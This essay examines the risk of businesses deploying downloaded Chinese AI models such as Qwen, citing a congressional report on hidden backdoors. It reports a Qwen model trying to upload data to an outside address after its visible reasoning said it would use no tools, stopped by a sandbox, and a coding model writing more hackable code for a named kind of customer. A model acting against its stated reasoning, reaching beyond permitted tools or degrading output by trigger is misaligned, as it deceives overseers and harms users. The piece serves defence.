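Many companies download models that someone else has trained, so they don't control the data, program or random numbers used in training. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China examined how American businesses use such models from China. The two Republican chairmen warn that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, which keep the original's behaviour without disclosing its origin. The report's fifth finding is that the models' behaviour can differ in ways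 that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one to power an assistant for guests and hosts and another to summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. It also reports that DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, so neither had a contractual right to demand training records. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, so it might have to wait that long to replace a model in which someone had discovered a backdoor.

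Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, which the committees say substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. But a backdoor in the weights that alters the model's answers would work equally well on any server.

Companies can also limit what a model can do, which helps whatever the trigger is. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) describes an incident that the AI company Cohere made public in October. Someone asked a Qwen model to write a detection rule, and it instead tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud address, although it had written in its visible reasoning that it would not use any tools. Cohere was running the model in a sandbox, which blocked the connection.

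Many people wondered whether this was a backdoor. Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) replayed the moment 64 times, and Wes reports that the destination varied. A backdoor built to steal data would presumably send it somewhere its maker controlled, so the variation suggests a confused model but doesn't prove it. The sandbox worked without anyone having to know which explanation was right.

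A sandbox helps less when the harm is in the answer itself. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write hackable code when told that the customer was an American defence contractor. As with DeepSeek-R1, this difference doesn't show that anyone planted it. The customer will use the code outside the sandbox, so they have to check all of it for flaws, whatever the prompt said.
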